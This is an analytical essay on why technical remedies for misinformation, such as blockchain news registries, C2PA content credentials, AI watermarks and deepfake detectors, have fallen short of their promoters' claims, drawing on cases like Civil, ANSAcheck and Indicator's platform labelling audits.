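# Why technical fixes for information integrity repeatedly overpromise

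## What was promised, and how a promise can be checked

Since about 2015, engineers, companies and governments have offered technical remedies for false or fabricated information, including permanent records of where a photograph came from, hidden marks in AI-made images, programs that check factual claims, and detectors for fake recordings. Several did much less in practice than their promoters had said they would. In February 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Good Morning America that labels would soon identify AI-generated images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, including images made with other companies' tools. In March 2026 the online publication Indicator reported a test in which Instagram labelled 15 of 105 AI-generated images.

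### Information integrity and three families of fix

According to *Multilateral Efforts on Information Integrity* (Yadav, Wanless and Lai, 2026), the term "information integrity" comes from information security, where it referred to the accuracy, reliability and consistency of data inside a single database or computer system. Governments have since applied it to whole societies. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2024) uses the term for the outcome of access to a variety of accurate, dependable and evidence-based sources, in which people encounter differing ideas, make informed choices and are better able to use their rights. Yadav and colleagues object that such definitions conflate the qualities of information, such as accuracy, with the results that good information ought to bring, such as informed choices.

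A digital signature can guarantee information integrity in the older sense, that a file has not changed since someone signed it. But the term is also used for helping voters make better choices, and whether a signature does that is a separate question.

One family of fixes records origin. Under C2PA, an open standard written by an industry coalition of the same name, a camera or program attaches a manifest to a file, stating how the file was made and edited, and signs the manifest cryptographically. Later tampering breaks the signature. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, contrasts these signed records, known as Content Credentials, with the older metadata in photo files, which anyone can edit. A watermark is a signal within the content itself. An encoder makes slight changes to the pixels or sound, and a matching detector reads them.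 The family also includes blockchain records, which are shared ledgers that are hard for any one party to rewrite.

Another family of fixes checks claims. An automated fact-checking system picks out a checkable statement, retrieves evidence about it and issues a verdict, though many systems do only part of this. The remaining family detects fakes by looking for traces that fabrication leaves behind. Intel's FakeCatcher, for instance, looks for signs of blood flow in the pixels of a face. Records of origin depend on toolmakers to attach them and platforms to preserve them. Detectors don't need the forger's cooperation, but they can only estimate whether something is fake.

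### Weinberg's case for the technological fix

All three families are technological fixes, meaning technical devices offered as the remedy for a partly social problem. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, meant the term as praise. He coined it in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018).

*Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) argues for technical fixes on the grounds that they require less persuasion. Weinberg reasoned that a social problem exists because many individuals behave badly, so solving it means persuading a great many of them to behave differently. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg therefore recommended looking for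 devices that reduce the amount of persuasion required. A woman has to accept an intrauterine device only once, but needs fresh motivation every day to take the contraceptive pill. He also credited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader with the observation that a safer car reduces traffic deaths sooner than a campaign for careful driving.

Some of Weinberg's proposals were much wilder. Johnston records that two days after the Watts riots of August 1965 ended, Weinberg wrote to a White House science adviser suggesting air conditioners for slum dwellings, since riots seemed to happen in the hottest weather. But Weinberg conceded in the 1966 essay that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. Their great merit, he wrote, was to buy time. When two sociologists later attacked the idea as simplistic, he replied that social fixes also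 have side effects, and a worse record of going wrong. His reply has some force in this field, because the OECD's governments themselves acknowledge that laws against disinformation can unduly limit free expression.

Weinberg (1966), in the lecture *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, also argued that success is easier to judge when the goal is technical. A hydrogen bomb either goes off or it doesn't, but it is harder to say when a city has been renewed enough. This difference helps explain a pattern in the later history of information fixes. Promoters of a device for a social problem tend to have plenty of technical evidence because that kind is easier to collect.

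Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, criticized this way of thinking in a 2013 book excerpted in Policy Options. He called it "solutionism", the habit of recasting complicated social situations as neat problems with computable solutions. He argued that the trouble starts when solutionists define a problem without investigating it, and that by the time they have solved it, the problem has changed. Weinberg had noticed a similar tendency but saw little harm in it. He remarked that Americans would have worried less about an energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available as the solution.

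Morozov's objection applies to fakes. If the remedy is a tool that spots AI-made pictures, people come to treat those pictures as the whole problem and overlook cheaper deceptions, such as the lookalike stand-ins and relabelled footage that Paris and Donovan describe in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*. Such a tool may still be well worth having, provided nobody reports its success as a success against deception in general.

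### What counts as overpromising

An overpromise is a public claim by an identifiable party that a fix will have a stronger effect than later measurement finds. An untested claim does not count, because it is unsupported but may turn out to be true. The flat statement that labels would identify AI-generated images on Instagram was an overpromise. Clegg also told Good Morning America that the labels would not be a "perfect solution" and that he hoped only for "a big step forward", and these hedged remarks were not overpromises.

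Developers, who build a system or write its specification, have often stated its limits themselves. Their claims therefore need separating from those of sellers and funders, who want other people to adopt the system or pay for it, and from those of journalists and politicians, who pass claims on, sometimes in a stronger form. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, write that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true". They add that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results without secure hardware inside it, and they want public expectations lowered to match the protection the methods give.

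In practice the groups overlap. Intel's announcement of FakeCatcher advertised 96% accuracy and quoted the researcher who designed the detector. The BBC's *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos* attributed the figure to the company, and the BBC asked to try the system. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI and other companies had pledged a "tamperproof" marker for every fake video. Before holding the companies to that word, one would have to check that it appears in the pledge itself.

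Developers sometimes make ambitious claims too. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, analysed 100 highly cited papers, working mainly from their introductions. They found that 82 presented the work as a means of limiting misinformation, and that 56 were vague about how this would happen. The most common kind of vagueness, found in 31 papers, was proposing to identify misinformation without discussing what anyone would do with it afterwards. One 2017 paper opens with a "plague of fake news" and then introduces a dataset of 12,836 short labelled statements, but leaves out who would use a system built on it and how. Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that such vagueness encourages overclaiming, because researchers cannot judge whether their means could achieve their stated end. The vagueness also makes the papers' claims very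 hard to test.

The distance between that dataset and an end to fake news is easier to see if one separates three levels of claim:

- The component works. The signature breaks when someone alters the file, or the classifier scores well on its test.
- People adopt it. Toolmakers build it in, platforms display the result, and users look at it.
- The information people see improves. They meet fewer falsehoods, or believe fewer of those they meet.

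AI labels can work at one level without working at the next. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, pointed out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in the March 2026 test. This shows that the component can work. But adoption is incomplete. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found that it did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai tool. Even complete adoption would leave the third level unproven, because Indicator also notes that ordinary users struggle to interpret the labels and that people dismiss true images as synthetic. Paris and Donovan argue more generally that media needs "social work" before it can serve as evidence. Supporting a claim at the third level requires measuring what people see or believe with and without the fix.

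### Error rates and the base-rate problem

Even at the lowest level, a single percentage can mislead. The true positive rate of a detector is the share of fakes that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of real items that it wrongly flags. Neither figure answers what a moderator or a reader most wants to know, which is how likely a flagged item is to be fake. That quantity is the precision, and it depends also on the base rate, meaning how common fakes are among everything the detector examines. If t is the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then

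precision = (t × b) / (t × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real posts. Researchers often test detectors on a set that is half fake and half real. On a social network, fakes may be far rarer, say 1% of posts. The table gives the results for a million posts in each case.

| | Half the posts are fake | 1% of the posts are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake posts | 500,000 | 10,000 |
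| Real posts | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Fakes flagged | 450,000 | 9,000 |
| Real posts flagged | 25,000 | 49,500 |
| Precision | about 95% | about 15% |
| Accuracy (share of all posts judged correctly) | 92.5% | about 95% |

The detector is the same in both columns. About 95% of its flags are right on the balanced test but only about 15% are right on the network, because 5% of a very large number of real posts is far more than 90% of a small number of fakes. Yet its accuracy is slightly higher on the network, where a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. A claim like "96% accurate" therefore means little without the two error rates and the mix of items behind it.

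To restore 95% precision at the lower base rate, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.05%, or one real post in 2,000. Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on the use. Flagged posts are still about fifteen times as likely as the average post to be fake, which helps human reviewers decide where to look first. But automatically removing every flagged post would take down more than five real posts for every fake one.

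Researchers often report a different number, the AUC, or area under the curve. Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more fakes but wrongly flags more real items. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because it does not depend on the base rate, the AUC is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to what happens on a network. If the scores of fakes and of real posts each follow a bell curve of the same width, the detector in the example has an AUC of about 0.98, yet 85% of its flags on the network are wrong.

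All of this assumes that the two error rates stay the same outside the laboratory, and often they don't. They can change because of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it handles in use. A detector trained on sharp studio video may misjudge a compressed phone clip, and one trained on last year's image generators may miss the output of this year's. Fact-checking systems have a similar problem. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite work by Glockner and others showing that many datasets rest on unrealistic assumptions about what information a system will have when it gives a verdict. A system that did well when given evidence may have none to use when a rumour is an hour old.

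Newberry's *Technological Fix* describes social problems as constantly evolving. Deception evolves partly because of adaptive adversaries, who deliberately change their behaviour after learning how a defence works. Someone with unlimited access to a watermark detector can alter an image a little at a time, checking after each change, until the detector no longer finds the mark. An adversary may also want false alarms. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks that make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic, so a forged AI mark could discredit a genuine and damaging photograph. They recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before anyone opens a watermark detector to the public.

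## Blockchain records for news photographs and articles

Between 2017 and 2020, several news organisations tried to record the origin of their work on a blockchain. Blockchain was fashionable enough then that fruit juice and vape companies were adding the word to their names (Hobbs, 2020, *How Civil Didn't Save Journalism*).

### What a ledger entry proves

To register a photograph or article, the publisher's software first computes a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint for the file. This step doesn't require a blockchain. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter or pixel gives a very different one. *Authenticating real news with ANSAcheck* (Lacity and Conway, 2020) reports that the Italian news agency ANSA uses a hash function called MD5. MD5 hashes are 128 bits long, so the chance that two different stories share one by accident is about 1 in 3.4 ×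 10³⁸.

The software then writes the hash to the ledger with the time and, in some systems, metadata such as the photographer, place and caption. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, many independent computers hold copies, so the publisher cannot backdate an entry or quietly rewrite it. A database gives nearly the same protection if the publisher signs each entry with a private key, because anyone can check the signature. The ledger adds protection only against a publisher who might replace an old entry and sign the new one, and a publisher could ease that worry by sending outsiders a daily copy of its hashes.

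A timestamp alone doesn't identify the publisher either. The parody site ansiacheck timestamps ANSA's articles on the Bitcoin blockchain without being ANSA, using code that its developer claims to have written in three hours. Someone still has to vouch that a particular key belongs to the agency. The site also mocks ANSA for using MD5, with some reason, because cryptographers have long been able to construct pairs of files that share an MD5 hash. An outsider can't use this method to match an existing story. But whoever prepares a text for registration, including the publisher, could in principle prepare a second version with the same hash and swap it in later, and a public ledger is meant to stop publishers from doing this.

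Finally, a reader's software hashes the copy on the screen and looks for the same value in the ledger, a search that any database could perform. A match proves that the copy is identical to the file someone registered at the recorded time, but not that the registered caption was true. ANSA's chief executive, Stefano De Alessandri, said in a webinar with the consultancy EY that the agency was telling readers only that "this story comes from ANSA" (CoinDesk, 2020). A failed match proves very little, because the hash changes whether a forger alters a photo or a platform shrinks it.

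Several organisations, including the US Department of Homeland Security, have drawn up models for deciding whether to use blockchain. FinDev Gateway's *Closing the “Blockchain for Development” Evidence Gap* (2018) sums up their general advice, which is that a simpler, centralised database is the better choice in the clear majority of cases.

### The News Provenance Project

The New York Times' research and development team began its News Provenance Project with IBM in July 2019. The launch statement, which *The New York Times Introduces the “News Provenance Project”* (Price, 2019) reproduced at length, was cautious and did not overpromise. The team hypothesized that added context might have a "positive or clarifying effect", and wrote that a blockchain "might in theory" let audiences determine a photo's source.

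The team interviewed 34 news consumers in three rounds, 15 about how they judge news photos and 19 as they tried out prototypes. Nieman Lab's *Here's how The New York Times tested blockchain to help you identify* (2020) quotes the design researcher Emily Saltz on "a tendency to accept almost all images at first glance". People who doubted a post were usually reacting to a slanted caption or headline and rarely suspected a faked picture. This is a serious problem for any record that readers must choose to consult, because most will see no reason to do so.

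The prototype therefore showed them the information in a mock social media feed. To build it, IBM's engineers loaded photo metadata from two publishers into Hyperledger Fabric, a type of blockchain that only invited members can join. In one example, a user called Susie shared a photo of a fire as though the fire were burning at that moment, and a label beneath it showed that the photo was seven years old. Clicking the label brought up a longer caption, credits, other photos of the fire and the photo's publishing history.

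A checkmark alone did not convince the test users. They preferred the word "sourced" to "verified", and several photos of an event persuaded them more than the edit history of one. Accounts differ on how much they cared where a photo had appeared before. Nieman Lab reports that they were less interested in how publishers had used a picture than in other headlines and links about the event. Ivancsics and Ghosh, two fellows on the project, recall that users found a timeline of the photo's appearances among the most useful clues. The fellows also found that people became confused or distrustful when they learned that a "blockchain network" had authenticated the metadata, so the team stopped mentioning the blockchain.

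In June 2020 the product manager Pooja Reddy wrote that the New York Times's blockchain prototype had "effectively helped" users make informed judgments about photos, according to The Block's *New York Times publishes details about its blockchain prototype project* (2020). This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a few dozen people and a simulated feed. It also supports showing readers dates, places and captions, which an ordinary database could have supplied. Nobody tested the blockchain against such a database.

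Ivancsics and Ghosh describe a harder trial in which a browser extension searched for matches to photos in a real Twitter feed. Twitter had stripped out the metadata and usually reduced the resolution, so exact hashes could not find matches. The team then used perceptual hashing, which gives similar pictures similar values, and accepted near matches, but a slight edit could change the value so much that the search found nothing. They also tried software that tags the objects in a picture, but it returned different tags for the same photo at different resolutions.

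The project's leader, Sasha Koren, said that before any such system could spread, camera makers would have to help photographers keep time and location settings exact, every news publisher would have to adopt common metadata standards, and all the platforms and chat apps would have to display the result. Marc Lavallee, who ran the research team, doubted that even flawless engineering would be enough, saying "if it doesn't actually matter to people, then it's not going to work." Reddy concluded in June that there was "a long way to go". By then the Times team was also working with Adobe and Twitter on the Content Authenticity Initiative. In *Emerging Media Technology*, Hamilton describes a later prototype from that collaboration, which used cryptographic "secure sourcing" to show where a photo came from.

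### Civil

The start-up Civil, which Matthew Iles founded with $5 million from the blockchain company ConsenSys, set out in 2017 to repair both the finances of journalism and public trust in it. Readers would buy a token called CVL, which they could use to tip reporters and to vote on which newsrooms could join. A token-holder who objected to an applicant would stake tokens, the newsroom would match them, and all token-holders would vote. Half of the loser's stake would go to the winner and half to those who had voted for the winner. Civil also planned to store articles permanently on Ethereum so that no future owner could delete them.

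In 2018 Civil's co-founder Matt Coolidge said in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Can Civil's Blockchain Save Journalism?* that he expected at least "a thousand" newsrooms on the platform by the end of the year. In November, Bromwich (2018) counted 18 in *Alas, the Blockchain Won't Save Journalism After All*. More than 100 organisations had signed up by March 2019, though Hobbs found it unclear what their membership meant in practice.

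Civil's token sale closed in October 2018 after raising about $1.45 million, against a minimum target of $8 million. ConsenSys had bought $1.1 million of that, according to Breaker's *Understanding Civil’s Failed Token Sale* (2018), which left about $350,000 from the public, or about 4% of the minimum. The Next Web (2018) reported that 1,012 people bought tokens and another 1,738 registered but never completed a purchase. One journalist who tried to buy tokens counted 44 steps. Civil offered refunds and planned a simpler sale, and ConsenSys committed a further $3.5 million, according to Nieman Lab's *Civil’s token sale has failed. Now what?* (2018).

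The newsrooms made little use of the technology. "We were paid in dollars and our readers interact with us in dollars," Larry Ryckman, editor of the Colorado Sun, told Bromwich. Most subscribers to Popula, another of the first newsrooms, also paid in ordinary money. Popula's editor, Maria Bustillos, did store a complete article on Ethereum in December 2018, more than a year after Civil's first white paper. She claimed it was a world first, according to CoinDesk's *Civil-Backed News Site Stores Full Article on Ethereum Blockchain* (2018). When Civil (2019) listed its publishing plug-in in the WordPress directory a year later, it still labelled the blockchain tools "experimental".

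The claim about trust was even weaker. Iles told Bromwich that a plug-in would let journalists sign their work to show citizens "that you in fact did write it". Bromwich objected that public distrust of the press had never come from confusion about who wrote the articles. Vivian Schiller, who ran Civil's foundation, conceded that people who regard the press as an enemy would not change their minds, and hoped only to give a signal to readers already looking for trustworthy news. Rick Edmonds, a media analyst writing for Poynter (2019), wondered why such a venture needed a blockchain when it could use "something a little more straightforward — like money".

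A second sale in March 2019 also failed. The token began trading at 23 cents and had fallen to about 0.6 cents by May 2020. Civil closed in June 2020. Iles told Poynter (2020) that the company had built "compelling technology" but had tried something "not ready for prime time".

MEDLab's *Civil*, a sympathetic post-mortem, puts much of the blame on timing, since far less plausible projects had raised fortunes from token sales only months earlier. An earlier sale might well have raised the money, but it would hardly have given readers a reason to want the ledger. Civil's conventional funding did have a lasting effect. The company gave $1 million in grants to its first 14 newsrooms, and Ryckman said the Colorado Sun could not have got on its feet without its help.

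### ANSAcheck and Verify

ANSA had a narrower problem, and blockchain suited it better. In spring 2020 false stories about the pandemic circulated under the agency's branding, and De Alessandri received dozens of calls, some from people in government, asking why ANSA was publishing them. ANSA and EY built ANSAcheck, which registers the hash of each story on Ethereum and adds a sticker that readers can click to check the story. Lacity and Conway report that ANSA had registered 532,727 stories by 6 October 2020. At first EY registered a batch every 15 minutes, at about 6 cents a story. It later cut the cost to about 0.6 cents a story by registering 500 to 600 stories together every six hours.

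Lacity and Conway also report that 38% of people who viewed an article clicked on the sticker to validate it. That rate would be remarkable, especially given the Times team's finding that readers accept images at first glance, but Lacity and Conway don't explain how it was measured. They disclose that EY supplied material for the case study and sits on the advisory board of their research centre.

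The system also offers less protection than it sounds. De Alessandri argued that if a story has no ANSAcheck tag, ANSA did not publish it. That is true only if ANSA registers everything it publishes, and the public has to take the agency's word for that. A clone site can also copy the sticker, as EY's Paul Brody acknowledges in *Blockchain can help news publishers fight risks posed by fake news websites*, so a careful reader has to take extra steps to verify a story. ANSAcheck has nevertheless outlived most of its contemporaries. EY's *How an Italian news agency used blockchain to combat fake news*, which dates from 2024 or later, describes it as still running and credits it with helping readers spot cloned ANSA pages early in the war in Ukraine, but gives no count of those readers.

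Fox Corporation began testing a similar system, Verify, in August 2023. By January 2024 it had signed 89,000 articles and images, according to Polygon, whose blockchain Verify used. The Block's *Fox Corporation onboards TIME as first publishing partner on Polygon-based Verify Protocol* reports that the total had passed 300,000 by that June, when TIME became the first outside publisher to join. Both totals measure publisher adoption and don't show whether any reader checked the entries.

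They also fall far short of what the consultancy Gartner forecast. In December 2019 it predicted that blockchain could authenticate "up to 30%" of the world's news and video by 2023. Danny O'Brien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to bet ten bitcoins against it in TechCentral.ie's *How blockchain could help block fake news* (2020). Others repeated the forecast with more certainty. Lacity and Conway cited it as an estimate that 30% of world news "will rely" on the technology, and Decker (2021), in *Blocking Fake News*, a summary of their work for the same university, stated the figure as fact without mentioning Gartner.

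### The search for results, and what survived

The shortage of evidence extended well beyond news. In 2018 three evaluation specialists, John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, reported on the MERL Tech site that they had looked for the results of blockchain projects in international development. They found 43 uses through internet searches, many advertised with claims such as costs "reduced up to 90%", in a passage Belshaw quotes in *Blockchain bullshit*. They found no documentation of the claimed results. They then contacted several of the firms by email, by phone and in person, and none would share data.

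Vota (2018) reported this in *Blockchain Use Case Failure*, with "Zero Impact Found" in the headline, and Burg protested in the comments, "We did not debunk anything". Burg was right, because internet searches and approaches to several firms can show that documented results were hard to find in 2018, but not that none of the 43 projects worked. Still, a firm with good figures would have had good reason to share them. Vota also cites the critic David Gerard, who examined a much publicised World Food Programme blockchain and found only one organisation on it, so it was in effect four redundant databases.

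The case for blockchain is stronger where the record-keeper might be distrusted. EY points out that ANSA can use its entries in court as evidence of what it published, and a judge has more reason to believe a record that the agency could not have altered. Brody argues more broadly that nobody should have to rely on a single authority to vouch for news.

Registering a photo as it is taken also leaves less opportunity to enter something false. Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford and the University of Southern California, worked with the start-up Numbers Protocol on a phone app that, when the user takes a picture, hashes it together with sensor data such as time and location.

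Much of this work carried over into later provenance standards. The Content Authenticity Initiative's ideas informed C2PA, whose Content Credentials rely on hashes and signatures and can be used with a blockchain but do not require one. Starling Lab's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* describes a prototype in which the camera signs the photo and software logs every edit in a private database anchored to a public ledger. The signature and edit history are then embedded in the published file in an open-standard manifest.

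## Signed metadata and watermarks for AI-generated media

The kind of manifest that records a news photograph's history can also record that an AI model made a picture. Since 2023, AI companies and social media platforms have promised to identify AI-generated media, mostly with these manifests and with watermarks. California and the European Union have since required AI-generated media to be marked.

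### One image, from generator to feed

Suppose someone asks an OpenAI tool for a picture of a flooded street and posts it on social media. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a generator that supports the standard records that the file is new, that AI made it, which tool was used and when. The generator then signs this record and embeds it in the file.

*AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026) explains the cryptography. Katz leads policy at Encypher, which sells provenance technology. Software hashes an image's pixels and metadata and signs the hashes. If the user then extends the sky in Photoshop, Adobe's software can add a second manifest describing the edit. The new manifest contains a hash of the old one, which makes it hard to change the picture's earlier history unnoticed.

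The record can be lost at any of six stages:

- Creation: the generator may write no manifest at all. Katz reported in August 2026 that Midjourney embedded none and had set no date for starting.
- Saving: a screenshot is a new file without the manifest, and some programs discard metadata when they export a picture. C2PA's guidance asks users to avoid both.
- Upload: platforms often drop the metadata when they convert a file, which Katz calls the most common failure. If a server recompresses the picture and keeps the manifest, the pixels no longer match the signed hash.
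- Reading: the platform's software has to look for a manifest and understand the version of C2PA that the generator used.
- Display: Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes use the data internally and don't show it to users.
- Viewing: the reader has to notice a small "cr" icon and click on it. C2PA advises publishers to explain the icon, because most people won't recognise it.

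Small losses at each stage add up to a large one. If each of six stages independently preserved the provenance record 90% of the time, only about 53% of images would still have it at the end.

A record that survives intact may still mislead. Katz gives the example of someone who points a signing camera at a deepfake on a screen. The signed record correctly states that the camera captured the image. Sony has tried to address this problem by storing depth information, which can show whether the camera faced a real scene or a flat display.

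### How a watermark test works

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture, but it holds very little data, often only a reference number that leads to a manifest stored elsewhere. C2PA therefore recommends combining signed metadata and watermarks with fingerprinting, which looks for near matches, as the New York Times team's perceptual hashing did. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) and its partner agencies call this combination Durable Content Credentials.

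The statistics behind watermarks are easiest to follow in text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from many candidates. In one well-known method, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to place a share γ of the vocabulary on a "green list", then makes the model more likely to choose tokens from that list. Because the list changes with every token, readers see nothing odd. A detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, g out of T.

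Someone writing without the key would use green words only by chance. The expected number is γT, and the standard deviation is √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The detector therefore calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is how many standard deviations the count lies above chance. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green ones. If it contains 140, z is about 5.7, and fewer than one unmarked text in 100 million would score so high. Now take a text of 20 words with the same 70% share. It has 14 green words where chance would give 10, so z is only about 1.8. Roughly one unmarked text in 17 would have at least as many, which is far too weak a basis for calling anything AI-made.

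At a green share of 70%, z equals 0.4 × √T, where T is the number of words. A detector that required a z of 4, to keep false alarms to about one in 30,000, would need 100 words. If someone rewrote the second half of a passage in their own words, the green share would fall to about 60%, and the detector would need 400 words. The method can also do little where only one word fits, as in a quotation or a date.

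Young and colleagues write that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing and work less well on short passages. They focus on images, audio and video, where they consider the methods more reliable. But they cite research in which attackers removed marks from these media almost completely with little visible or audible damage, and they expect state-backed attackers to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Watermarks are much more useful when casual users crop a picture or take a screenshot without trying to hide anything.

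AI companies have started to mark text anyway. Anthropic published details of its text watermark in August 2026, and Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reports that Google already appeared to be doing something similar with its Gemini models' output.

### What companies and governments promised

In July 2023 leading AI companies gave the White House voluntary commitments on the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, which included safety testing and developing robust ways to mark AI-generated audio and visual content. An executive order that October also cited watermarking as a way to achieve safety and security, and a defence bill then called for a competition to evaluate the technology. RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) responded that hype might be masking "very real system challenges", which had so far kept watermarks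 from being widely used even outside AI, for purposes such as tracking digital content and managing copyrights.

The platforms' pledges followed in 2024. Besides Nick Clegg's statement for Meta, Indicator quotes Patrick Corrigan of LinkedIn, who said in May that the company wanted an experience in which "everyone can accurately identify AI-generated images and video". In September, Laurie Richardson of Google said the company was "focused on helping people better understand" how content had been made and changed.

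Some of these promises are easier to test than others. Clegg made a flat prediction, but Corrigan and Richardson did not. Corrigan stated an aim specific enough for an audit to show how far LinkedIn is from reaching it. Richardson's promise is so broad that Google could keep it by helping almost anyone understand almost anything.

C2PA's specifications claim far less than some of its promoters do. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026), the specifications' only security claims are that software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. But promotional material (the paper cites a 2025 Adobe video) and public statements by advocates have sometimes suggested more.

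### Labels on social media

Indicator ran the first large test of the labels in October 2025. Over three weeks, its staff published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own in-app tool but no other AI videos, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings, and said labelling was a work in progress that would improve.

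Labelling had improved on most platforms by March 2026, when Indicator ran its second audit by posting more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 out of 105 and was the only platform that had not raised its share since October.

IPTC (2026) traced many of the failures to incompatible records. OpenAI and Google put the statement that AI made a picture inside a signed C2PA manifest, but use different versions of the specification. Meta puts the same statement in an ordinary, unsigned metadata tag that IPTC designed. The platforms differ in which of these they seem to read:

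| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Reads C2PA manifests | Reads the unsigned IPTC tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's but not Google's | Yes |
| Instagram | 14% | No | Yes |

LinkedIn recognised all the content from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta. Pinterest surfaced content from OpenAI and Meta but missed Google's. Each platform in effect covered two of the three companies, which fits a score of 67% if the test drew about equally on all three.

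IPTC recommends that generators write both a signed record and an unsigned tag. That would probably raise the scores quickly, but anyone can add, change or delete the unsigned tag. A platform that trusts the tag will identify more AI images from honest users but will also be easier to fool.

Observers disagree about why the platforms have been so slow. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that they had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" but lacked the will. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who co-founded a deepfake detection company, likewise concluded that disclosure was not their highest priority. But journalists and technologists who met in June 2026 reported that the standard is hard to implement, partly because it affects every step of producing content, according to Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*. The table suggests that both explanations are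 partly right. Google and OpenAI chose versions that did not work equally well everywhere, which is a coordination problem. Instagram's apparent failure to read C2PA manifests at all is harder to excuse, since Meta helps to steer the coalition and LinkedIn managed to read them.

The audits measured the share of AI posts that platforms labeled, or the true positive rate. Indicator posted only synthetic media, so its results do not show how often platforms wrongly label real photographs. The conditions were also fairly easy, since the March test used generators whose makers had promised to mark their output. People who want to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark, which leaves platforms with nothing to detect.

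### The companies' own detectors

Someone who finds no label on a suspicious image can try a detector run by the company whose generator might have made it. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such detectors at thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no public detector, although California law had required one since 2 August. The testers ran 243 tests on the detectors they found, and only one company's detector recognised all the images made with that company's own generator.

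This standard is strict, since a detector that missed a single image would fail. The tests also took place within days of the legal deadline, when several tools were still previews. But recognising images that a company marked itself is about the easiest task in the field, because the company controls both the mark and the detector.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) describes weaknesses in three companies' detectors. Its staff saw Google's detector miss a Google image that someone had photographed on a screen. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview, and that its watermark was designed to survive common edits but might not survive heavy cropping. OpenAI's detector could check images and sound but not video.

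AI companies have made progress towards a common system. OpenAI now embeds SynthID, Google's watermark, in its output and also checks for C2PA metadata. But OpenAI's detector still recognises only material made or modified with OpenAI's tools, so a journalist with a picture of unknown origin has to try one company's website after another. If none of them finds anything, the picture may be a real photograph, an AI image made before watermarking, a marked image that someone has altered, or the output of a tool that adds no mark.

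### How many published images carry credentials

Katz argues that this ambiguity will shrink because unsigned material will stand out and attract more suspicion as cameras and microphones come to sign their recordings by default. C2PA already advises readers to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That advice makes sense only if most legitimate content has credentials, and so far very little does.

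IPTC runs a crawler called Metawatch that checks images on websites for metadata. By July 2026 it had analysed 6,845 images and found C2PA manifests in 15, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. The share had risen from 0.09% in May, but a handful of images accounts for the whole increase.

Most of the other sites where Metawatch found manifests belong to news publishers, such as the Kathmandu Post and the Astana Times. Its count therefore shows how rarely credentials reach readers of such sites. It does not measure the proportion of AI images that carry a mark, and it excludes the social media feeds that Indicator tested. News publishers were among the first organisations to take an interest in provenance, so one might have expected them to be ahead. OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, more than any other signer, and no camera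 maker had signed any.

Of the 15 manifests, 13 passed validation. One failed because the signing certificate had expired. The other failed because the image had changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes a file.

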